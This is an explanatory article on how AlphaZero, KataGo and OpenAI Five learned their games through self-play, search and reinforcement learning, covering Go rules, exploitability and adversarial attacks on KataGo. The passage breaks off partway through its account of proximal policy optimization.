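# Superhuman game-playing systems: how AlphaZero and OpenAI Five learned to win, and how such systems can be beaten

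## What are these systems, and what do "superhuman" and "robust" mean?

AlphaZero and OpenAI Five are computer programs that learned to play strategy games mainly through self-play, which means they generated their own training data by playing against current or past copies of themselves. AlphaZero plays the board games chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. OpenAI Five plays Dota 2, a video game for two teams of five. Both reached or passed the level of the best human players. Researchers have since beaten programs of the same type with strategies that lose to ordinary amateurs. The clearest case is in Go, where they beat KataGo, an open-source program similar to AlphaZero.

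Earlier game programs had beaten champions, but mostly with knowledge that people had put in by hand. The usual design combines a search function, which looks ahead through possible continuations, with an evaluation function, which scores the positions found. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) traces this design to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing. TD-Gammon, a 1992 backgammon program, was an early exception because it learned its evaluation function from games against itself. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, still used hand-made evaluation and very fast search. Programs did not reach this level in Go until March 2016, when AlphaGo beat the top professional Lee Sedol four games to one, at least ten years earlier than experts had expected. AlphaGo Zero, its 2017 successor, learned without the records of human games that AlphaGo had started from.

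### The three systems

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, built AlphaGo and later presented AlphaZero, in December 2017. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero as a general version of AlphaGo Zero's method. The program starts from random play and is given only the rules of the game. DeepMind trained separate instances for chess, shogi and Go, and each beat a champion program. Because AlphaZero was tested against programs, we can only infer that it plays better than people from the fact that those programs already did.

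OpenAI, the company that later released ChatGPT, built OpenAI Five. The system trained from June 2018 to April 2019, and that April it beat OG, the reigning Dota 2 world champions (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021, *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*). Five copies of one neural network each played one member of the team. They played a slightly restricted version of the game, with 17 characters to choose from instead of the usual 117 and without a few items that let one player control several units at once.

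David Wu, of the trading firm Jane Street, created KataGo and published it in 2019. In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, Wu (2020) kept AlphaZero's training method but added improvements that cut the computation required by a factor of about 50. He compared KataGo with ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reconstruction of AlphaZero, whose training took the equivalent of about 74 years on a single graphics processor (the work was spread over 2,000). KataGo became stronger than ELF OpenGo after the equivalent of 1.4 years. Wu released the code and trained networks, and volunteers have continued the training since November 2020. By July 2026, KataGo's site listed about 95 million training games and 944 networks. "KataGo" therefore refers to a long series of networks, and a result against one may not hold against the next.

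The later tests use KataGo in place of AlphaZero mainly because DeepMind never released AlphaZero. Searching a program for flaws requires playing it many times, and anyone can run KataGo at home. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) had another reason for choosing KataGo in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. It was the strongest publicly available Go program, and they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit.

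KataGo is a good but imperfect stand-in for AlphaZero. It also learns to predict things that AlphaZero does not, such as which player will own each point of the board at the end, and it receives some hand-designed information about the position. Wang and colleagues point out that these changes protect KataGo from some weaknesses of earlier Go programs, so they probably don't explain its defeats. Timbers and colleagues attacked a private replica of AlphaZero with some success.

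### How such a system learns

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from a reward. The system receives rewards for its actions, and the training procedure adjusts it so that actions that led to high rewards become more likely. AlphaZero receives a reward only at the end of a game: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss. This reward doesn't show which moves contributed to the result. For Dota 2, where a game takes about 20,000 decisions, OpenAI added smaller rewards during the game, such as for collecting resources.

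In self-play, a system trains against copies of itself, so its opponent is always about as strong as it is. This helps because a beginner learns little from losing every game to a grandmaster. But it also limits the training data, because every position comes from a game between players much like the system itself.

A neural network is in effect a very large formula with millions of numerical settings, which training adjusts. A policy network gives each possible move a probability, and a value network estimates the expected result from a position. In AlphaZero and KataGo, one network produces both outputs. AlphaZero scores a win as 1 and a loss as −1, so in a game without draws, a value of 0.8 means a 90 per cent chance of winning (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8).

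At full strength, both programs choose moves using Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), a look-ahead method that grows a tree of possible continuations, rather than simply playing the move their policy network rates highest. The policy output steers the search towards promising branches, and the value output evaluates the positions the search reaches. The usual measure of how much a program searches is the number of search steps, or *visits*, per move. OpenAI Five does no such search and draws each action directly from its policy.

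Chess, shogi and Go are two-player zero-sum games, in which whatever one side wins, the other loses. Dota 2 is also one if each team counts as one player. Every such game has a *value*, the average result that a perfect player can secure no matter what the opponent does. The value of chess is widely believed to be a draw, though nobody has proved it.

### The rules of Go, and Dota 2 in brief

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the crossing points of a 19 × 19 grid. Once placed, a stone stays where it is unless it is captured. An empty point next to a stone along a grid line is a *liberty* of that stone. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group and share their liberties. When the opponent fills a group's last liberty, the whole group is captured and comes off the board. Tromp and Taylor's *The game of Go* gives the complete rules in ten short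 statements, one of which forbids any move that repeats an earlier board position.

A group is *alive* if the opponent cannot capture it against correct defence. The standard way to live is to enclose two separate empty points, called eyes. The opponent would have to fill both eyes to capture the group, but cannot fill either one first, because a stone played there would have no liberties and would capture nothing while the other eye is open. A group that can neither make two eyes nor escape is *dead*, even while its stones are still on the board. Two opposing groups without eyes often enclose each other. The side that runs out of liberties first then loses its stones, so a player who miscounts liberties can lose a huge group in one move. KataGo's rules page also defines a stricter category, the *pass-alive* group, which the opponent cannot capture even if its owner never answers a move.

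A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Under *area scoring*, each side gets one point for each of its stones on the board and each empty intersection that it alone surrounds. White, who moves second, receives a fixed bonus (*komi*) of around seven points, usually including a half point to prevent ties.

The treatment of dead stones at the end of a game is important to one of the attacks on KataGo. Human players agree on which stones are dead and remove them before counting, but programs usually count the board as it stands. One dead stone inside a large territory can then stop it from scoring, because the empty points around the stone border both colours and count for neither player. Wang and colleagues used rules like these in their matches, with a komi of 6.5 and one exception: enemy stones enclosed by a pass-alive group are removed automatically.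 KataGo had trained on variants of the same rules. Under them, a program that passes too early can lose a game that human players would agree it had won.

In Dota 2, two teams of five players start from bases in opposite corners of a square map. Each player controls one hero with its own abilities. The heroes fight, gather gold and buy items that make them stronger, and a team wins by destroying a building called the Ancient in the enemy base. A game takes about 45 minutes, and each team sees only the parts of the map near its own units and buildings.

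### Strength on average and strength in the worst case

A *superhuman* system is one that beats the best human players in ordinary games under stated conditions. Those conditions can determine whether a system qualifies. Wang and colleagues found that the strongest KataGo network of their day was about as good as a top-100 European player without search, and far better than any living player with a search of 4,096 visits per move. Handicaps matter as much as search. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reported that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo by two games to one in July 2026, with a head start of two stones in every game. He had said beforehand that beating such a program on even terms was "currently impossible", according to International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*.

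All of this concerns *average-case* strength, which is how well a system does against strong opponents who simply try to play well. *Worst-case* strength is how well it does against an opponent who looks for that system's particular weaknesses. A system is *robust* if it stays hard to beat even then. OpenAI was aware of this difference in 2019. Berner and colleagues write that winning one showmatch against the champions "does not prove a broad understanding" of what human players can come up with, so they opened OpenAI Five to the public for four days to see whether inventive play could exploit it consistently. More than three thousand teams tried. This was a harder test than a match against professionals, but it still fell well short of the worst case because four days gave players little time to study the system.

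Even in rock-paper-scissors, a player can have one of the two kinds of strength without the other. Suppose a win scores 1 point, a loss −1 and a tie 0, and a player chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each.

| Opponent | Average result per round for the player who favours rock |
|---|---|
| Always rock | ¼ − ¼ = 0 |
| Always paper | ¼ − ½ = −0.25 |
| Always scissors | ½ − ¼ = +0.25 |
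| Random, one third each | 0 |

Against a field of random opponents this player breaks even, and no number of such games would reveal a fault. Someone who always plays paper takes a quarter of a point per round from the same player, for as long as the player does not change. Always playing paper is here the *best response*, the strategy that does best against one fixed opponent. The *exploitability* of a strategy is how much a best response gains against it beyond the value of the game:

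exploitability(*s*) = max over *t* of *u*(*t*, *s*) − *v*

Here *u*(*t*, *s*) is the average result of an opponent who plays *t* against *s*, and *v* is the value of the game for that opponent. Rock-paper-scissors treats both sides alike, so *v* is 0 and the exploitability of the rock-heavy strategy is 0.25. Choosing each sign a third of the time has an exploitability of 0. Always playing paper, the best response to the rock-heavy strategy, has an exploitability of 1, because an opponent who notices it can play scissors and win every round.

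Nobody can compute exploitability exactly for Go, which has roughly 10<sup>172</sup> possible positions. Researchers can instead train an *adversary*, a player whose only purpose is to beat one fixed system, the *victim*, by legal moves. A true best response would do at least as well as the adversary, so the adversary's result gives a lower bound on the victim's exploitability. If the two swap colours from game to game, perfect play by both would give each side half the points, so the lower bound is whatever share the adversary wins beyond half.

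A high win rate alone does not show that the victim has a particular flaw, because an opponent who was simply better at Go would win too. Wang and colleagues therefore tracked how much computing their adversaries used and looked for *non-transitivity*, a cycle of results in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, as in rock-paper-scissors. Their adversary beat KataGo even when KataGo was playing at strengths beyond any human professional, yet it lost to amateurs. A rating cannot represent such a cycle, because it places all players on a single scale of strength. The people who run KataGo's site rate each network in games against a variety of others "to avoid rock-paper-scissors", but all of these are KataGo networks with similar training.

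The case for calling AlphaZero superhuman also relies on transitivity, because AlphaZero beat programs that had beaten people. That inference is reasonable among players who are all trying to play good Go, but it doesn't show that a program can withstand an adversary trained only against that program. If an adversary fails, the resulting lower bound on the program's exploitability may still be far too low, since a longer search or a different method might have found a way to win. A claim that a program is robust therefore needs to state its own conditions, starting with how much computing power the attackers had and how freely they could play against the program.

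## How does AlphaZero learn a board game from its rules alone?

AlphaZero trains one neural network by playing games against itself, running a search before every move. It stores the move recommendations from each search and, after the game, who won. Training then adjusts the network so its outputs come closer to these records, and the program uses the adjusted network to play the next games. The first network has random settings, so the first games are little better than random play. In DeepMind's runs, a large group of machines played games with the latest version of the network while a small group kept updating it.

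DeepMind first described the method in a 2017 preprint. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) published a revised account, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, in *Science*. The algorithm is the same in both, but some of the training figures differ.

### The network's inputs and outputs

For a position *s*, the network returns the policy output **p**, which is a list of move probabilities, and the value output *v*. The value is given from the point of view of the player whose turn it is.

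DeepMind encoded each position as a stack of grids the size of the board. For Go the stack has 17 grids. Eight mark the current player's stones, now and at each of the seven previous turns, and eight do the same for the opponent. The last grid shows which colour is to move. The network needs the earlier turns because Go forbids repeating a position, and the current position alone isn't enough to tell which positions have already occurred. DeepMind used 119 grids for chess and 362 for shogi, because those games have several kinds of piece and extra rules such as castling. The network outputs a probability for each move. Go has 362 possible moves (361 points and the pass), and Silver and colleagues used 4,672 outputs for chess and 11,259 for shogi. The program sets the probability of illegal moves to zero and rescales the rest.

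Most of the layers in between are *convolutional*. A convolutional layer applies the same small filter, here 3 × 3 points, at every place on the board, so a network that learns a pattern in one corner can also detect it in the others. But information spreads by only one point per layer. A stone on one side of the board can affect how the network evaluates the other side only after many layers, and AlphaZero's network has about 40.

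### One step of the search

AlphaZero's search is nearly the same as AlphaGo Zero's, which *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes in detail. The current position is the root of a tree, and each branch is a move. For every move *a* from a position *s*, the tree stores four numbers: its visit count, *N*(*s*, *a*); the sum of the values found below it, *W*(*s*, *a*); their average, *Q*(*s*, *a*) = *W*/*N*; and its *prior*, *P*(*s*, *a*), the probability the network gave the move in advance.

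A search step has four stages. In *selection*, the program starts at the root and keeps following the move with the highest score until it reaches a position it has not evaluated before. In *expansion*, it adds the legal moves from that position to the tree, with their counts at zero. In *evaluation*, it runs the network once on the new position. The policy output gives the priors of the new moves, and the value output estimates the result. If the game is already over, the program uses the actual result instead. In *backing up*, it returns along the path to the root, adding one to each move's visit count and the new value to each move's total. The sign of the value flips from one move to the next, because a good position for one player is bad for the other.

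The score that decides the selection is

score(*s*, *a*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) + *c* × *P*(*s*, *a*) × √(total visits) / (1 + *N*(*s*, *a*))

where "total visits" is the sum of *N*(*s*, *b*) over all moves *b* from the position, and *c* is a constant. The first term favours moves that have turned out well so far. The second is a bonus for moves that the network rates highly and the search has rarely tried, and *c* sets the size of that bonus. Matthew Lai, who worked on AlphaZero at DeepMind, posted the program's settings on a chess forum, and according to Lai (2018), in *Alphazero news*, *c* starts at 1.25. Wu used 1.1 for KataGo.

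In an example position, *c* = 1.5 and all 32 visits so far have gone to two moves. The remaining probability is spread thinly over many other moves.

| Move | *Q* | *P* | *N* | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.60 | 30 | 1.5 × 0.60 × √32 / 31 ≈ 0.16 | 0.26 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.10 | 2 | 1.5 × 0.10 × √32 / 3 ≈ 0.28 | 0.33 |

Move A has the better average and a much higher prior, but the search tries B next because it has rarely visited B. Suppose this visit returns a value of −0.10. B's average falls to (0.05 + 0.05 − 0.10)/3 = 0, its score drops to about 0.22, and the next step goes back to A. If the visit had returned 0.35 instead, B's average would have risen to 0.15 and its score to about 0.37, so the search would have stayed with B. As visits accumulate, the bonuses shrink, and the search uses most of its remaining steps on the move with the best average.

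The priors strongly influence which moves the search examines at all. In this example, a third move with a prior of 0.001 and no visits would score less than 0.01. If A kept its average of 0.10, the search would need more than 5,000 steps before it tried that move, but AlphaZero ran 800 steps for each move in training.

Older chess programs use *alpha-beta search*, which assumes best play by both sides and passes the value of the single best line up to the root, so one badly misjudged position can decide the move. AlphaZero instead averages its evaluations of all the positions it has searched below a move. Silver and colleagues argue in the preprint that the network's errors tend to cancel out in such an average. The priors also let AlphaZero search far fewer positions. In chess it searched about 60,000 a second, compared with 60 million for Stockfish, a champion program that uses alpha-beta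 search.

### Choosing a move and adding noise

When the search ends, the program chooses its move by the visit counts at the root. The probability of playing move *a* is

π(*a*) = *N*(*a*)<sup>1/τ</sup> / Σ<sub>*b*</sub> *N*(*b*)<sup>1/τ</sup>

where τ is a setting called the *temperature*. With τ = 1 the probabilities are simply shares of the visits, so in the example above (before the extra visit) the program would play A with a probability of 94 per cent and B with 6 per cent. As τ approaches 0, it always plays the most visited move. Visit counts are more reliable than averages for this purpose. A move with two visits may owe a high average to one lucky evaluation, but a move collects hundreds of visits only if its average holds up as the search goes deeper.

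AlphaGo Zero used τ = 1 for the first 30 moves of each training game to make the games vary, then a τ close to 0. The AlphaZero settings that Lai posted have the same 30-move limit. In matches, AlphaZero always plays the most visited move.

Training games need a second source of variety, because a move with a tiny prior might otherwise never get a visit, however good it is. Before each search in a training game, the program therefore mixes random noise into the priors at the root:

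*P*(*s*, *a*) = 0.75 × *p*<sub>*a*</sub> + 0.25 × η<sub>*a*</sub>

Here *p*<sub>*a*</sub> is the network's probability for the move, and the η values are random numbers that add up to 1 over all legal moves. DeepMind drew them from a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameter α controls how evenly the noise is spread. A small α puts nearly all the noise on a few moves. DeepMind set α to 0.3 for chess, 0.15 for shogi and 0.03 for Go, which has the most legal moves of the three in a typical position.

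If the neglected move from the example draws a noise value of 0.4, its prior rises from 0.001 to about 0.10 and its score to about 0.85, so the search tries it immediately. If the move is bad, its average soon falls and the search goes back to other moves. The noise changes the priors only for the first move of each search, and all later moves in the tree use the network's priors unchanged.

### Learning from the stored games

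After each game, the program stores one record per position, containing the position *s*, the search probabilities **π** and the final result *z* (1, 0 or −1) for the player who was to move. A game of 200 moves gives 200 records, but they all share one result, so a position can get credit or blame it didn't earn, and these errors average out only over very many games. Wu calls this a bottleneck of the method because the value output learns from a single noisy result per game, while the policy output gets a new target at every move.

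In each training step the program draws 4,096 stored positions at random, runs the network on them and changes its settings slightly to reduce the following *loss*, a measure of error:

*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − Σ<sub>*a*</sub> π<sub>*a*</sub> log *p*<sub>*a*</sub> + λ‖θ‖²

The first term is the value error. If the network's estimate was 0.2, the error is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64 after a win and (−1 − 0.2)² = 1.44 after a loss. Over many games, this error is smallest when the estimate equals the average result.

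The second term, called the *cross-entropy*, measures how far the network's move probabilities are from those of the search. In the example, the network gave A 0.60 and B 0.10, while the search gave them 0.94 and 0.06, so the term is about 0.62. If the network had matched the search's probabilities exactly, the term would have been about 0.23, its lowest possible value for this position.

The last term is *regularisation*. θ stands for all the network's settings, ‖θ‖² is the sum of their squares, and λ is a small constant (0.0001). The term penalises large settings, which makes the network less likely to memorise chance details of particular games.

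### Why copying the search improves the network

AlphaZero trains its network to match the move probabilities produced by the search. The search usually finds better moves than the network alone because it has examined what happens next. Suppose a chess network gives a certain capture a prior of 60 per cent, but the capture loses the queen two moves later. The search follows the capture, reaches the positions without the queen, and shifts its visits to other moves. Training then lowers the network's prior for captures of this kind. In later games the search doesn't have to rediscover the problem and can use its steps to look further ahead along other moves.

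Silver and colleagues describe this as a form of *policy iteration*, a classic method that alternates between estimating how good the current way of playing is and finding a better one. In AlphaZero, the value output learns to make the estimate from the results of games, and the search finds better moves. In small problems, where a computer can keep an exact table of all positions, each round is guaranteed to be at least as good as the last. AlphaZero only approximates both steps, so it has no such guarantee, and DeepMind had to observe its progress in practice. AlphaGo Zero's strength rose smoothly, without the swings and forgetting that earlier research on self-play had suggested. Silver and colleagues later repeated AlphaZero's training several times with similar results.

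AlphaGo Zero was much stronger with search than without it. The fully trained program had an Elo rating of 5,185 with five seconds of search per move, while its network alone, playing the move it rated highest, had a rating of 3,055. On the Elo scale, a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four. Still, training had made the network, run just once per move, nearly as strong as the first AlphaGo, which had a rating of 3,144 using a large search on 176 graphics processors.

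The search can't improve much on random play until it has some reliable information. This first comes from the ends of games, where the rules alone determine the result. The value output learns to judge positions just before the end, the search then uses those judgements slightly earlier in the game, and this repeats back towards the opening. After three hours of training, AlphaGo Zero mostly chased captures, as human beginners do. By 19 hours, its games showed the basics of life and death and of territory. *Ladders*, long series of forced threats to capture that can run across the whole board, are among the first things people learn about Go, but AlphaGo Zero learned them surprisingly late.

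Imitation helps only where the search finds something better than the network's first choice, a limit that matters for KataGo's later defeats.

### From AlphaGo to AlphaZero

DeepMind reached this design in several stages. The table uses Silver and colleagues' names for the versions of AlphaGo. Tensor processing units (TPUs) are Google's own chips for neural networks.

| Program | Human games in training | Networks | Rollouts | Hardware in matches |
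|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (October 2015) | Yes | Two | Yes | 176 graphics processors |
| AlphaGo Lee (March 2016) | Yes | Two | Yes | 48 TPUs |
| AlphaGo Master (January 2017) | Yes | One | Yes | 4 TPUs |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | No | One | No | 4 TPUs |
| AlphaZero (2017) | No | One | No | 4 TPUs |

AlphaGo Fan's policy network first learned to predict the moves of strong human players, then improved by playing against itself. A separate value network learned to predict who would win those games. To judge a position during the search, the program combined the value network with *rollouts*, quick games played to the end with simple, partly hand-made rules. AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol, was similar, but its value network learned from games played by the full program rather than by the policy network alone. AlphaGo Master already had the new network and training method, but it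 still started from human games and kept the hand-made parts.

AlphaGo Zero dropped the human games, the hand-made features and the rollouts, and it put the search inside the training loop. It also merged the two networks into one, which predicted moves slightly less accurately but estimated results better. The merge raised the program's rating by about 600 points. Switching to *residual* layers, which add their output to their input and so make very deep networks easier to train, raised it by about another 600.

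To test how much human games help, DeepMind took a network with the same design as AlphaGo Zero's and trained it only to predict human moves. It predicted 54 per cent of the moves in a set of professional games, compared with 49 per cent for AlphaGo Zero's network. But AlphaGo Zero played considerably better, and overtook the human-trained network within its first 24 hours of training.

AlphaZero dropped several features of AlphaGo Zero that worked only for Go or needed extra tuning. Rotating or mirroring a Go board doesn't change what the position means, so AlphaGo Zero turned each position into eight training examples. This doesn't work in chess, where pawns move only forward and castling differs between the two sides of the board, so AlphaZero didn't do it even in Go. AlphaZero also estimates the expected result instead of the chance of winning, because chess and shogi can end in a draw.

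The other main change is that AlphaZero always uses its latest network to play the training games. AlphaGo Zero used its best network so far, and replaced it only when a new one won more than 55 per cent of 400 test games. AlphaZero also kept nearly the same settings for all three games, while DeepMind had tuned AlphaGo Zero's search specifically for Go.

### What DeepMind still supplied

AlphaZero learns a board game from its rules alone if the rules include a perfect simulator. Given any position and move, this program returns the exact next position, the list of legal moves and, at the end of the game, the result. Every search step depends on it. Such a simulator is easy to write for a board game, but not for most practical problems.

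The preprint lists what else DeepMind supplied. The input and output grids match the shape of the board and encode special rules such as castling, promotion and the return of captured pieces in shogi. The amount of noise at the root depends on the typical number of legal moves in each game. DeepMind also set a maximum game length. Chess and shogi games that exceeded it counted as draws, while Go games stopped after 722 moves and the program scored the board as it stood. None of this information identifies good moves. AlphaGo Zero was even free to fill in its own eyes, a disastrous habit that programmers had explicitly prohibited in all earlier Go programs.

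### Training time and hardware

AlphaZero's training required an enormous amount of computing but not much time. For one board game, DeepMind used 5,000 first-generation TPUs to play the training games and far fewer second-generation TPUs to update the network.

| | Chess | Shogi | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training steps | 700,000 | 700,000 | 700,000 |
| Search steps per move | 800 | 800 | 800 |
| Training games (preprint) | 44 million | 24 million | 21 million |
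| Training time (preprint) | 9 hours | 12 hours | 34 hours |
| Training time (*Science*) | 9 hours | 12 hours | 13 days |
| TPUs updating the network (preprint) | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| TPUs updating the network (*Science*) | 16 | 16 | 16 |

In chess this amounts to more than 1,300 finished games per second. AlphaGo Zero's three-day run produced only 4.9 million games, but it used 1,600 search steps per move. Its longer run, with a network twice as deep, produced 29 million games in 40 days.

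The two papers differ most on Go, where the same number of training steps took 34 hours in the preprint and 13 days in the *Science* paper. The figure of 21 million games applies only to the shorter run. The longer run probably produced many more, since the same number of TPUs played for about nine times as long. This would also explain why the program improved more with each step. AlphaZero overtook AlphaGo Lee after 165,000 steps and 8 hours in the preprint, and after 74,000 steps and 30 hours in the *Science* paper.

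The papers also differ on the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the network. The preprint starts all three games at 0.2, while the settings Lai posted for the later version start Go at 0.02. AlphaZero examines 80,000 chess positions a second in the preprint but 60,000 in the *Science* paper. Lai believed that the first figure came from the opening position only, and that the second covered all moves of the games.

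The total compute for Go is therefore hard to state as one number. Playing the training games on 5,000 TPUs used about 19 TPU-years over 34 hours, and about 178 over 13 days. Wu estimates about 41 TPU-years, which matches neither duration. Most researchers did not have access to even the smallest of these amounts.

### How KataGo reduced the cost

KataGo keeps AlphaZero's training loop, selection rule and root noise. Wu's main training run used at most 28 graphics processors for 19 days and produced 4.2 million games, a fifth of the number in AlphaZero's shorter Go run. His changes made each game more informative or reduced the computation needed for each evaluation.

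One change KataGo makes is to vary the amount of search from move to move. Training the value output takes many finished games, which favours short searches, but training the policy output takes long ones, because a short search rarely departs from the priors and so provides little new to learn from. AlphaZero's fixed 800 steps per move is a compromise. KataGo gives a quarter of its moves a full search, at first of 600 steps and later of 1,000, and gives the rest only 100 steps, later 200. Only the fully searched moves become training data, while the quick ones help finish the game sooner.

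A second change deals with a side effect of the root noise, which leads the search to visit many bad moves. AlphaZero's network then learns to give those moves some probability too. KataGo gives each move the search has tried at the root a minimum number of visits, enough to show whether it is better than it first looked. If it is not, KataGo subtracts the extra visits before storing the search result, so the network doesn't learn to play the move because of them. The network still learns from moves that turn out better than expected.

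KataGo uses *global pooling* to address the slow spread of information in convolutional networks. At several points in the network, it computes averages and maximums over the whole board and feeds them back to every location, so distant events can immediately influence a local judgement. This is needed in *ko* fights, for example, where players make threats elsewhere on the board to win back the right to recapture a stone.

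KataGo's extra predictions cover the opponent's next move, the final score and the final owner of each point. According to Wu, they help because when a player loses by misjudging one corner, AlphaZero's training signal shows only that the game was lost, while KataGo's also shows which corner changed hands. Wang and colleagues note that these predictions speed up training but do not choose moves in play.

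KataGo's hand-made input features mark stones with one, two or three liberties, stones that a ladder can capture, and pass-alive areas. The network has to compute any higher number of liberties, which is relevant to the attacks that capture very large groups.

To measure the effect of each change, Wu repeated the first two days of training with one component missing at a time.

| Component removed | Training needed to reach the same strength |
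|---|---|
| Varied search budgets | 1.37 times as much |
| Minimum visits, with subtraction afterwards | 1.25 times |
| Global pooling | 1.60 times |
| Prediction of the opponent's move | 1.30 times |
| Prediction of ownership and score | 1.65 times |
| Hand-made inputs and minor Go-specific shortcuts | 1.55 times |

Multiplied together, these factors give about 9, well short of the 50-fold saving over ELF OpenGo, which is itself a rough estimate. Wu thinks the short runs understate the benefit, because the effects of several changes were still growing when the runs stopped. Some of the remaining difference probably comes from engineering. KataGo also started with a small network and enlarged it three times, reaching AlphaZero's size only after seven and a half days. By Wu's rough formula, an evaluation by the first network took about 1/24 as much computation as one by the last.

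By the time Wang and colleagues attacked KataGo, its latest networks had trained for the equivalent of over 40 years on a single graphics processor, compared with 1.4 years for the original run.

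## How did OpenAI Five learn to play Dota 2?

OpenAI Five learned from rewards in games against itself, without the search that AlphaZero runs before every move. OpenAI trained it for ten months on thousands of processors, using an existing learning method. The company had expected to need new ideas for a game this long, but concluded that the main thing missing had been scale (OpenAI, 2019).

### Why Dota 2 is hard to learn

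Dota 2 runs at 30 frames per second, and OpenAI Five chooses an action for each hero on every fourth frame. This adds up to about 20,000 decisions per game, compared with about 80 moves in chess and 150 in Go. Most of these decisions have little effect on their own, but a plan may take several minutes, or thousands of decisions, to produce results.

Most of the map is also hidden, so a player has to remember where the enemies were and guess what they are doing now. Players have far more options than in chess, where a typical position has about 35 legal moves, or Go, where it has about 250. Berner and colleagues counted an average of 8,000 to 80,000 available actions per decision in the two games against OG, depending on the hero.

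OpenAI (2018) states that the program uses no search but gives no explicit reason. Speed was probably one reason. Dota 2's code takes milliseconds to compute a frame, while a chess or Go program takes nanoseconds to compute a step. If a frame takes one millisecond, a search of 800 steps, the number AlphaZero used in training, would take at least 3.2 seconds per decision (at four frames per step), or about 18 hours per game. A search would also have to start from the exact state of the game, which neither team knows, and predict what nine other heroes will do at the same moment.

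*Thoughts on Esport AIs* (2018) points out that without search, the neural network itself has to contain everything needed to carry out a long plan. Training is also harder, because AlphaZero's network can copy the moves its search ranks highest, while OpenAI Five has no stronger player to copy and must learn from rewards alone.

### One network in five copies

At every decision, the network receives about 16,000 numbers that describe the game. They cover up to 189 units, including each unit's position, its speed and its health over the last 16 decisions. OpenAI used these numbers instead of the picture on the screen because it wanted to study strategy rather than vision, and because drawing every frame would have multiplied the computation needed for training. The numbers contain only information that a human player could also obtain, and OpenAI left out a few things that are available to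 humans. The network receives all of this at once, whereas a human has to click through the map and menus to find it.

The network first condenses the numbers into one long list and passes it to an *LSTM* (long short-term memory), a layer that keeps an internal state of 4,096 units and updates it with each new observation. This memory means that an enemy hero who has disappeared from view can still influence the next action. The LSTM holds 84 per cent of the network's roughly 159 million settings. The network computes both the policy output and the value output from the LSTM's state. Training traces errors back through only 16 decisions at a time, about two seconds of play, although plans may last much longer.

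The five copies of the network, one per hero, have the same parameters, but each has its own memory and an extra input that identifies its hero. Since teammates share what they can see, the copies receive almost the same information. The copies can't send each other messages, but the final design combines part of their processed inputs by taking the highest value across the five, so a detail that only one copy receives can reach the others.

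Each action has several parts. The network picks a main action, such as moving, attacking or casting a spell, and then any details that action requires, which can include a delay of zero to three frames, one of 189 units as the target, and one of 81 points on a small grid around that unit. With up to 30 main actions, there are up to 30 × 4 × 189 × 81 = 1,837,080 combinations, most of which are invalid or meaningless at any given moment. The network assigns probabilities to the options for each part separately, so it doesn't have to score every combination.

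### Estimating whether an action was good

Learning from rewards requires working out which actions contributed to them. The training procedure uses each action's *advantage*, which is the future reward that follows the action minus the average future reward the current policy would collect from the same situation. A positive advantage means the action did better than the policy's average.

Nobody can observe the advantage directly, so the procedure estimates it from the value output *V*. In OpenAI Five this output predicts the sum of all future rewards, with later rewards counting for less, and not just the result of the game. After one decision, the difference between what happened and what the network had predicted is

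δ<sub>*t*</sub> = *r*<sub>*t*</sub> + γ*V*(*s*<sub>*t*+1</sub>) − *V*(*s*<sub>*t*</sub>)

where *r*<sub>*t*</sub> is the reward just received and γ is the *discount factor*, a number slightly below 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. Suppose the network predicts 2.0 before an attack, the attack earns 0.4, and the new prediction is 2.1. Treating γ as 1 for simplicity, δ is 0.4 + 2.1 − 2.0 = 0.5, so things went better than predicted.

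Some effects of an action show up only later. *Generalized advantage estimation* therefore adds up the later differences as well, with shrinking weights:

advantage estimate = δ<sub>*t*</sub> + (γλ)δ<sub>*t*+1</sub> + (γλ)²δ<sub>*t*+2</sub> + …

If the next two differences in the example are −0.1 and 0.2 and the rest are zero, then with λ = 0.95 the estimate is 0.5 − 0.095 + 0.18, or about 0.59.

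*High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) describes the setting λ as a compromise between bias and variance. With λ = 0, the estimate uses only the first difference, so any error in the value output affects it directly. With λ = 1, the estimate uses all the rewards that followed instead of later predictions, but it also varies with the luck of every later action, which would make it very noisy in a game of 20,000 decisions.

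OpenAI set λ to 0.95, so the weights shrink to about a third after 20 decisions, or 2.7 seconds. Later rewards have to reach the estimate through the value output. For example, if a hero moves into a strong position, the predicted reward must rise right away, long before the hero wins a fight from there.

### Proximal policy optimization

OpenAI trained the network with *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. PPO is a *policy gradient* method, meaning that it raises the probability of actions with a positive advantage and lowers that of actions with a negative one. It is hard to choose how much to change the network at each step, because the advantages come from games played by the old version and become unreliable once the new version plays differently. A single step that is too large can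 ruin a good policy, and the network must then learn from games played by the bad one.

PPO compares the new probability of each recorded action with the old one and stops rewarding changes beyond a limit:

ratio = new probability / old probability

objective = min(ratio × *A*, clip(ratio, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × *A*)

*A* is the advantage estimate. The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest end of that range. OpenAI Five used ε = 0.2, so the range was 0.8 to 1.2. Training changes the network to increase the average objective over many actions. The table gives an example for an action whose old probability was 0.10.

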